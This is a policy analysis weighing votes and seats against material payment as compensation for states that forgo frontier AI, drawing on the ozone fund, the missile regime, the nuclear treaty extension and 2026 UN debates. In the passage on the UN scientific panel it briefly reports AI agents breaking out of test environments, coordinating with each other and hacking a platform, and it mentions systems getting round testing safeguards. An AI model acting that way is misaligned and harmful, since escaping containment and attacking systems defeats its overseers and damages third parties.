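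India had secured a promise of all agreed costs under the Montreal Protocol. By 1997 it was still waiting for most of that money, but it had not given it up in exchange for a voting seat. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) reported that India had expected about $2 billion and received just over $10 million. Two years later, Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* put the net cost of India's phase-out at $1.6 billion and the grants approved so far at $24 million, or 1.5 per cent of the cost. India had not yet had to cut anything, because the first binding limit on developing countries, a freeze on CFC consumption, began in July 1999. The Indian estimates may also have been high, since a larger estimate supported a larger claim.

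The order of events favoured the recipients, because donors had contributed more than $847 million by early 1999, before the freeze began. But the delay also gave countries a perverse incentive to build new factories and later ask the fund to pay for closing them. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant that made halons (ozone-damaging chemicals used in fire extinguishers) while it was building others. The Executive Committee eventually refused to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995. Recipients held half the committee's seats, so an equal say did not prevent it from making rules that some of them disliked. An AI fund could similarly refuse to compensate states for data centres built after a certain date.

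The fund has far outlasted the three years its founders first planned for. NRDC's *Countries Agree on a Nearly Billion-Dollar HFC Phasedown Fund* reports a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Protocol's technical panel estimated that the next three years would require $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that $695 million was approved in November. That would be a sharp cut, but the figure may be the previous $965 million with its digits swapped by mistake.

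Compensating states for forgoing frontier AI would be harder. A refrigerator factory could switch to another chemical and keep selling refrigerators, so the fund had to cover only the cost of switching. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute, and nobody knows how much a state would lose by forgoing it. In 1990 the donors were prepared to raise $240 million, which is roughly $600 million at today's prices, or about 15 per cent of the cost of one frontier cluster.

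### The missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a group of states that restrict exports of missiles, large drones and their parts. Seven rich countries announced it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* describes it as a voluntary association without a treaty. Its strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, including rockets for launching satellites. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting these, and joining does not entitle a state to buy them.

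A member does get a strong form of voice, because the group works by consensus. Each member can block changes to the rules and the admission of others. In 1993 the United States adopted a policy of asking most new members to give up missiles above the 300-kilometre threshold. The four states below joined between then and 1998, according to the accession dates in India Strategic's *What is MTCR?*

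| State | What it ended or limited | Year it joined |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Ended the Condor II, a ballistic missile it was developing with Egypt and Iraq | 1993 |
| Brazil | Shelved military missile plans but kept a satellite launcher | 1995 |
| South Africa | Ended a space rocket programme that could have produced long-range missiles | 1995 |
| Ukraine | Accepted limits on missile exports and development but kept its Soviet-made Scud missiles | 1998 |

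Membership cannot have been necessary to end such programmes, because other states ended theirs without it. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* notes that Egypt and Iraq also abandoned the Condor II, and that Taiwan shelved or eliminated a rocket programme. None of the three is a member. Iraq had little choice after losing the Gulf War in 1991. The more informative case is Taiwan, which depended on the United States for protection and gave way without becoming a member.

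American pressure probably mattered most in Argentina. President Carlos Menem's government was short of money, had lost its foreign partners in the project and wanted better relations with Washington. It cancelled the missile about two years before joining. It may have expected membership as a reward, but it had enough other reasons to cancel.

**Sanctions relief** was valuable to states that exported weapons. A 1990 American law penalised foreign companies that traded in missile technology, and the United States used it against South Africa's state arms company in 1991. The law exempted exports approved by the government of a Missile Technology Control Regime member, but a country could get the same exemption without joining if it had a suitable agreement with Washington. China promised in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, and the United States lifted missile sanctions on it. China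 later applied for membership, but the regime has never admitted it.

**Trade access** is harder to separate from membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime. A 1993 American policy allowed the government to consider, case by case, sales to members' civilian space programmes. This was useful to Brazil, which wanted foreign parts for its satellite launcher. Ukraine's factories built rockets for Sea Launch, a commercial venture with Boeing that needed American permission to operate. In March 1998 Ukraine agreed not to supply turbines for a nuclear reactor in Iran, and the United States offered civilian nuclear cooperation and supported Ukraine's membership.

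Ukraine's accession to the Missile Technology Control Regime gives some idea of how much it valued the seat itself. It joined only after the United States, which had wanted it to give up its Scud missiles, made an exception. Ukraine apparently valued the missiles more than membership and the trade that came with it, or at least thought it could keep them and still join if it waited. India, which joined in 2016 without giving up its long-range missiles, must have seen some value in membership, although it also hoped for easier access to technology.

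On this evidence, material benefits and American pressure could often secure restraint without a seat, which fits the view that only material benefits produce restraint. But the regime let these states keep what they valued most. Brazil kept its launcher, much as a state under an AI agreement might keep a data centre for running existing models. A state that had to give up everything with a military use might have asked for more.

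### The permanent nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. At the end of the term, a majority of the parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

The nuclear powers therefore needed the votes of non-nuclear states, which were the great majority of members. Extending the treaty for fixed periods would have let the non-nuclear states keep some of this leverage for later. By making the treaty permanent, they gave up a strong form of voice and the option of letting their own promises lapse.

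The nuclear powers wanted to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. They needed a majority of 90 of the 178 parties, and more than a hundred sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension. But Indonesia and some other non-aligned states preferred renewable periods. Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Kuwait and Lebanon would not accept a permanent treaty unless Israel joined it and opened its nuclear sites to inspection. A narrow or bitter vote would have weakened the treaty, which depended on its members' willingness to keep to it.

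South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, suggested linking extension to disarmament principles and stronger reviews. Selezneva (2025) describes the result as a package of three decisions (on the review process, on principles and objectives, and on indefinite extension) and a resolution on the Middle East. The parties adopted it without a vote on 11 May 1995. Albin argues in *Justice and Fairness in International Negotiations* (2001) that the conference could not have reached these decisions without addressing questions of equity. If so, fairness helped produce an agreement that nearly everyone accepted, but the nuclear powers could probably have won the extension itself without it.

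The package contained little new material benefit. Members already had a right to peaceful nuclear technology. A month before the decision, the nuclear powers had also given new assurances that they would not attack non-nuclear members with nuclear weapons and would help them if someone else did. The powers gave up little by doing so, and all except China kept exceptions to the promise not to attack.

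The extension took legal effect at once, while the other side's promises were political and mostly concerned the future.

| Promise in 1995 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A review conference every five years, with more preparatory meetings | The parties have kept holding them, though the pandemic delayed the 2020 conference to 2022 |
| A treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 | States adopted one in 1996, but too few of the required states have ratified it for it to take effect |
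| Early agreement to stop producing material for nuclear weapons | There is still no treaty |
| Systematic efforts to reduce nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia made large cuts, but the nuclear powers have kept and modernised their arsenals |
| Efforts towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons | Israel remains outside the treaty, and the region has no such zone |

So the non-nuclear states got the meetings they had been promised but few of the results. The meetings did produce more detailed promises. The 2000 conference agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament, and the 2010 conference agreed on an action plan. According to a contribution to the Hiroshima Report (2013), these documents made the duty to disarm more specific and established that the nuclear powers must account for what they do to fulfil it.

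Of the six review conferences since 1995, only those two have agreed on a substantive final document. The conferences work by consensus, so any nuclear power can block criticism of itself. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposal about the Middle East, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied. In May 2026 the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

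The failed 2026 draft would have given the non-nuclear states little. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) calls it very modest and writes that it would have formally reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Inter Press Service (2026) reported that negotiators had weakened much of the language on the nuclear powers' obligations. Many delegations criticised the text in their closing remarks, so it might have failed even without the dispute over Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament.

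### How non-nuclear states judged the exchange

Many non-nuclear states think they got too little in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, a 2013 article, finds that much of the developing world sees the regime's problems as overwhelmingly about fairness. Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting that year because a promised conference on the Middle East had not taken place. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers refused to take part.

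However, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other members still benefit when their neighbours do not build nuclear weapons, so they can resent the 1995 exchange and still prefer the treaty to no treaty.

This also limits what they lost by making the treaty permanent. With 25-year renewals, they could have demanded more disarmament before voting for another term in 2020. But a threat to let the treaty end would have been hard to believe, because many of them would have been less safe without it. States that forgo frontier AI out of fear would have the same difficulty. They could more believably threaten to extend the limit on AI for two years instead of ten, since a short extension would keep them safe while they kept bargaining.

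The 1995 package that extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest example of the risk of giving up a vote in return for a hearing. The non-nuclear states agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, which gave up their leverage over a decision the nuclear powers needed from them. In return, they received regular opportunities to ask for disarmament. An AI agreement could avoid this by making each extension depend on whether the leading states had delivered the money, access or cuts they had promised.

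### The three bargains compared

| | Ozone fund | Missile regime | Permanent nuclear treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states gave up | CFCs and similar chemicals | Some long-range missiles and rockets | The choice of whether to renew the treaty |
| Voice | Half the committee seats and a double majority | A seat in a group that works by consensus | More frequent reviews, but no further vote on extension |
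| Material benefit | $160 million at first, and a promise to cover agreed extra costs | Possible trade access and relief from sanctions | Little that was new |
| Outside option | Keep making the chemicals and face trade bans | Keep the programme and face American pressure | Vote for fixed periods and probably lose |
| Order | Money began before limits | Restraint usually began before membership | Permanence came before disarmament |
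| Result | India and China joined, and the fund still operates | All four joined, but Brazil and Ukraine won exceptions | The treaty became permanent, but many promises remain unfulfilled |

The strongest restraint came with the most money and the most effective voice, as the third view predicts. But this pattern cannot show that either one caused the restraint. India and China never had to choose between a fund without votes and votes without a fund. Between 1987 and 1990 they gained a fund, equal seats, a new voting rule and a way out together. Scientists had also gathered much stronger evidence that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and the trade bans had begun. The money might have been enough alone or in combination with any one of these other changes.

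The outside options differed too. China could have expanded its CFC production for years, whereas Argentina was struggling to pay for its missile. Three cases are too few to estimate the separate effects of voice, money, pressure and outside options on a government's decision, even if those effects are the same in every case.

The cases are also a biased sample, because all three ended in agreement. A fair comparison would include offers that countries turned down. India refused the nuclear treaty after taking part in the talks, for example, and the United States never joined the seabed bargain. If countries often refused offers that gave them just as much voice, the seats in the successful cases would look less important.

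Records of what governments discussed before deciding would be more useful than a few extra cases. The Chinese ministries' refusal to sign without aid, for example, shows what they demanded in advance. Similar records from India for 1989 to 1992 might show whether its negotiators would have accepted the same money from a fund run by the World Bank, where donors hold most of the votes.

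## What governments ask for in AI talks and what they are offered

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Some governments wanted a part in making the rules, some wanted technology, and some mainly wanted other countries not to restrict them. Nobody had offered these governments anything for forgoing frontier AI, so their speeches show what they ask for in public when they don't have to give anything up in return. We can't tell from the speeches what they would accept in a bargain.

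### Requests at the UN

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Eight of the statements bear most directly on compensation.

| Government | What it asked for | Would a vote provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape | Yes, and a hearing might be enough |
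| South Africa | An African part in making the rules, and more mineral processing and technology in Africa | Partly |
| DR Congo | A part in setting standards, and a fund to build up AI capacity | Partly |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, training and affordable access | Only if the vote controlled access |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models | No |
| Nigeria | Freedom to use AI for development | Only if it could keep the rules light |
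| Argentina | No regulation in advance | Only if it amounted to a veto |
| Pakistan | A slower frontier that does not shut others out | Partly |

Barbados came closest to asking for voice alone. Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued that AI will affect every state, so every state should have an opportunity to shape the rules. But an opportunity to shape the rules is less than a vote on them, and leading states could claim to have provided that opportunity by holding a consultation.

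South Africa and DR Congo asked for both voice and material benefits. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reported that DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not become "mere users" of technology from elsewhere or simply receive standards they had little part in writing. In the General Assembly, the country's prime minister backed a capacity-building fund. Both governments also connected AI to their minerals, including DR Congo's cobalt. They may hope to use the minerals to gain a voice as well as investment, and neither suggested it would accept less of one in return for the other.

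Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for material benefits. Many developing countries would struggle to buy these because high public debt leaves them little room for expensive AI programmes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026). Yet Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the Assembly's debate, described AI as a question of governance, including who designs it and who is accountable for the harm. A government's emphasis evidently depends partly on which official is speaking and in what role.

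India would be much harder to compensate with a seat. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models, which is the right a state would give up by forgoing frontier AI. This position resembles India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though defending the right publicly does not show that India would reject every offer of compensation for limiting it.

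Nigeria and Argentina both resisted restrictive approaches, for different reasons. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia", but acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war. He wanted AI for health care, education and farming, and most proposed training limits would let people keep using existing models for these. Nigeria might therefore object less to an actual agreement than to the general idea of one. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to giving anyone the power to limit what others create. A seat on an AI council would give Argentina a share of the power he opposes, so it would be useful to his government mainly for blocking decisions.

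Pakistan came closest to naming terms for restraint. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI development seriously but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions hold the rest back, existing divides will widen and safety will become a strategy of exclusion (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He wanted governments to settle these matters in UN forums open to every state.

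The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would meet only part of Pakistan's condition. It would stop large training runs in the United States and China too, but those two countries would make up the first Executive Council, and Dar said decisions could not rest with a handful of capitals.

Pakistan's statement gives some support to the view that a fair say can replace payment, because Dar attached a procedural condition to a limit and named no sum of money. However, Pakistan has no frontier AI to give up, and Dar also called for equitable access to the technology. A government that sets a procedural condition may also want it met on top of full payment, rather than in place of part of it.

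Of these eleven governments, those with the most to give up showed the least interest in a seat. Japan's prime minister pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international principles that Japan had helped launch, and offered to host a summit. South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits of AI. Like India, both countries presented themselves as organisers or suppliers. They may already expect a place in any serious body, and if so, offering them one would add little. But Canada and Germany, which also have AI programmes, joined a call to explore a new international institution.

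The setting probably made voice more prominent than it would be in a private negotiation. The UN can give states a place to speak but not advanced chips, so speakers had reason to ask for a voice. They could also ask for a vote without giving up their claim to technology, so a government that wanted chips far more than votes might have made the same speech as one with the opposite preference.

Civil-society groups from developing countries have made more specific demands. In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for investment in global public compute and for governments to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. In climate talks, this principle means that all countries share a duty but richer ones carry more of it. In an AI agreement, it could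 justify later or looser limits for poorer states, like the ten extra years developing countries got under the Montreal Protocol. Donors give up little by granting extra time, but doing so would be riskier with AI if cheaper training let those states approach today's frontier in the meantime.

### What the existing bodies offer

None of the bodies or initiatives below asks a state to forgo frontier AI. The last column shows the highest level of voice an ordinary participating government gets, on a scale from a hearing to a veto.

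| Body or initiative | Who takes part | What it can decide | What it allocates | Step of voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | The content of its own assessments | Nothing | None for governments |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing binding | Nothing | Hearing |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | China and states that join it, such as Pakistan | Depends on its voting rules | Possibly training and infrastructure | Seat |
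| Finnish and Norwegian call | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Nothing by itself | Nothing | None yet |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members | Common principles, if all agree | Nothing | Veto over the text |

**The UN scientific panel** can influence governments through its publications. As the General Assembly opened, it released a brief describing how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated with each other and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A government that learns of such risks from the panel may value restraint by others more highly and so need less compensation. Any government can get this benefit by reading the panel's reports. Barbados was due to host the panel's second meeting in person in November 2026, which gave a small country some standing but no control over AI.

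**The UN Global Dialogue** gives every government a chance to speak. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the first one in Geneva on 6 July 2026 by warning that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone, including its developers, could keep up with (The News International's *UN Chief warns AI is outpacing the world's ability to govern it* (2026)). The co-chairs then produced a non-binding summary of the discussion. The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

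The Dialogue is nearly useless as compensation because every UN member can speak there whether or not it limits its AI. Excluding states that refuse such limits would solve this, but it would also end the universal participation that Pakistan and others value in the Dialogue.

The World AI Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative with Pakistan as a founding member, is more promising as compensation because China has something to share. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Wency Chen, 2026) describes a Chinese offer to developing countries that combines training and infrastructure with a bid for more influence over global governance. If members could vote on who received the training and computing power, a seat would provide both voice and material benefits. If China decided alone, a seat would bring information and goodwill, and members would depend on China much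 as other countries depend on American suppliers.

But the organisation's stated purpose is to promote AI development, and its likely members seem to want that. At the Shanghai conference where China presented its offer, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued that countries should seize AI's opportunities before regulating it. China would have to change that purpose before it could make restraint a condition of membership, and it might lose members by doing so.

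China also promotes open-source models, which other countries can download and run. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should be free to choose their AI technology and warned against forcing them to take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Offering a state access to a model that anyone can download gives it little reason to accept restraint, since it could refuse the agreement and still use the model. A leading state would have to offer something better than the open models, such as guaranteed computing power or monitored use of its newest systems.

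The Finnish and Norwegian call began on 21 September with leaders of twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, while the United States stayed out (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). By the next day, 21 countries and the European Commission had joined (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) opens by referring to AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders want developers to test models before release, independent experts to evaluate them, and governments to adopt common standards and explore an international institution.

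Testing before release might delay a model, or prevent its release if the results were bad, but a company could still train it. Most of the models tested would belong to American or Chinese companies. The signatories are therefore asking mainly that other countries' developers accept checks, and have not offered to forgo anything themselves.

Still, a seat in the institution could become valuable if companies needed its approval to sell their models in the signatories' markets. This would resemble Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, but it would certify models instead of jurisdictions. The signatories also have some bargaining power because they include the Netherlands, and any control on advanced chips would need Dutch cooperation. They could reserve votes for states that accepted limits on training, though some signatories might then leave.

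The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to negotiate it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Governments would agree to keep humans in control of AI, disclose risks and incidents, allow independent checks and put AI to beneficial use. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband had already told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards through the G20.

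Choosing the G20 leaves out many of the governments that asked for voice. Of the eight in the first table, only India, South Africa and Argentina are members in their own right. The African Union has a seat and could speak for Nigeria and DR Congo, but Barbados, Bangladesh and Pakistan have no seat. The G20 works by consensus, so each member can formally veto a sentence in the final text, but a government that loses the argument can sign the text and ignore it. A vote on a fund or a training threshold would probably be worth more than this veto.

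### Agreements outside these bodies

The UN Security Council has stronger formal powers than any of these initiatives. On 23 September it held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. Elected members might one day be paid for their votes, as they have been in other crises, but only if the permanent members wanted a resolution on AI.

The United States and China have also made a narrow deal on AI incidents. This is evidence that the two leading states can cooperate without giving anyone else a place in the talks. A state that forgoes frontier AI may still be safer because of such a deal, and so lose less overall by holding back, but it gains no voice.

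Other agreements include more participants but demand less of them. *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (Davison, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations signed the closing text of a February summit in New Delhi. The signatories endorsed wider access to AI resources but could not agree on how to regulate the technology. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. The companies' participation matters because they hold the information any council would need. A pledge to share warnings gives governments some of that information, but no say over what the companies build.

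### The American position

The United States opposes giving any international body authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that concerns about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, and that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

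The United States does offer other countries material benefits. Kratsios said that it wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI. At a summit in Washington on 25 June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had urged governments to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies instead of trying to control every layer of the technology at home (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Anthropic's foreign customers had still not regained access to Fable after the American order when Helberg spoke, which illustrates why a partner might want a vote on suspensions before relying on such an offer.

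China is more favourable to a formal body. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks little by taking this position while American opposition makes such oversight unlikely, so the position doesn't show whether China would obey a council that voted against it.

The American refusal makes a seat worth less because the council could not decide what American developers do. It also makes restraint less attractive, because a state that stops would gain less safety if American companies carried on. If other countries tried to agree on a limit without the United States, the council's decisions might be worth $10 billion to the state with a serious AI programme in the earlier example, down from $50 billion, because decisions about American AI accounted for the other $40 billion. The value of the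 safety it gained from others' restraint might fall from $20 billion to $5 billion. These figures are again invented.

| | With the United States | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the council's decisions (V) | 50 | 10 |
| Worth of voice | 0.8 × (0.1 × 50 + 5) = 8 | 0.8 × (0.1 × 10 + 5) = 4.8 |
| Net cost of forgoing (C) | 60 − 20 = 40 | 60 − 5 = 55 |
| Material promise needed | (40 − 8) / 0.6 ≈ 53 | (55 − 4.8) / 0.6 ≈ 84 |

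Without the United States, the necessary promise rises by about $30 billion, of which $25 billion comes from the lost safety and only about $5 billion from the weaker seat. The remaining states therefore could not make up for the American absence by offering each other more votes, and fewer states would have to pay a larger total.

The example assumes that the state values its standing as much as before, but it might value it less, since belonging to a body that the strongest AI power ignores confers less rank. A council could still have some influence over American companies. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both asked the Security Council for common standards. Companies might follow such standards voluntarily or to keep customers abroad. They would probably accept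 tests more readily than a ban on training larger models, and the US government could order them not to cooperate.

A later American offer of a real vote might be unusually credible, because a president would risk criticism at home for reversing such a public position. But the next president could reverse the policy again, so forgoing states would still need the protections described earlier, such as deposits and laws passed before signing.

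### Seats that could serve as payment

As of early December 2026, a seat in any of these bodies could not replace much of the material payment for forgoing frontier AI. The UN Dialogue is also open to states that refuse to forgo it, the scientific panel has no seats for governments as such, and neither the Finnish and Norwegian institution nor the Manchester Compact exists yet. The World AI Cooperation Organisation comes closest, but a seat there could serve this purpose only if China shared control over what it provides and made restraint a condition.

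For states without an AI programme, the capacity-building fund that DR Congo supports may be the easiest place to start. Donors could give recipients half the votes, as in the ozone fund, and reserve both votes and money for states that accepted a training limit. In the earlier example, voice made up for most of what such a state gave up, but that assumed a council with power over the leading states. A fund without that power would have to compensate states more with money, and if the United States did not accept limits too, signing might make them little safer.

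States with serious programmes would need votes on something larger, such as the training threshold or the chips in a jointly controlled data centre. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call could write these powers into the institution they want to explore, and invite the United States and China to join later. They would have to decide whether their own companies should stop before the Americans did. If they waited, they would keep their bargaining power but have no restraint of their own to offer.
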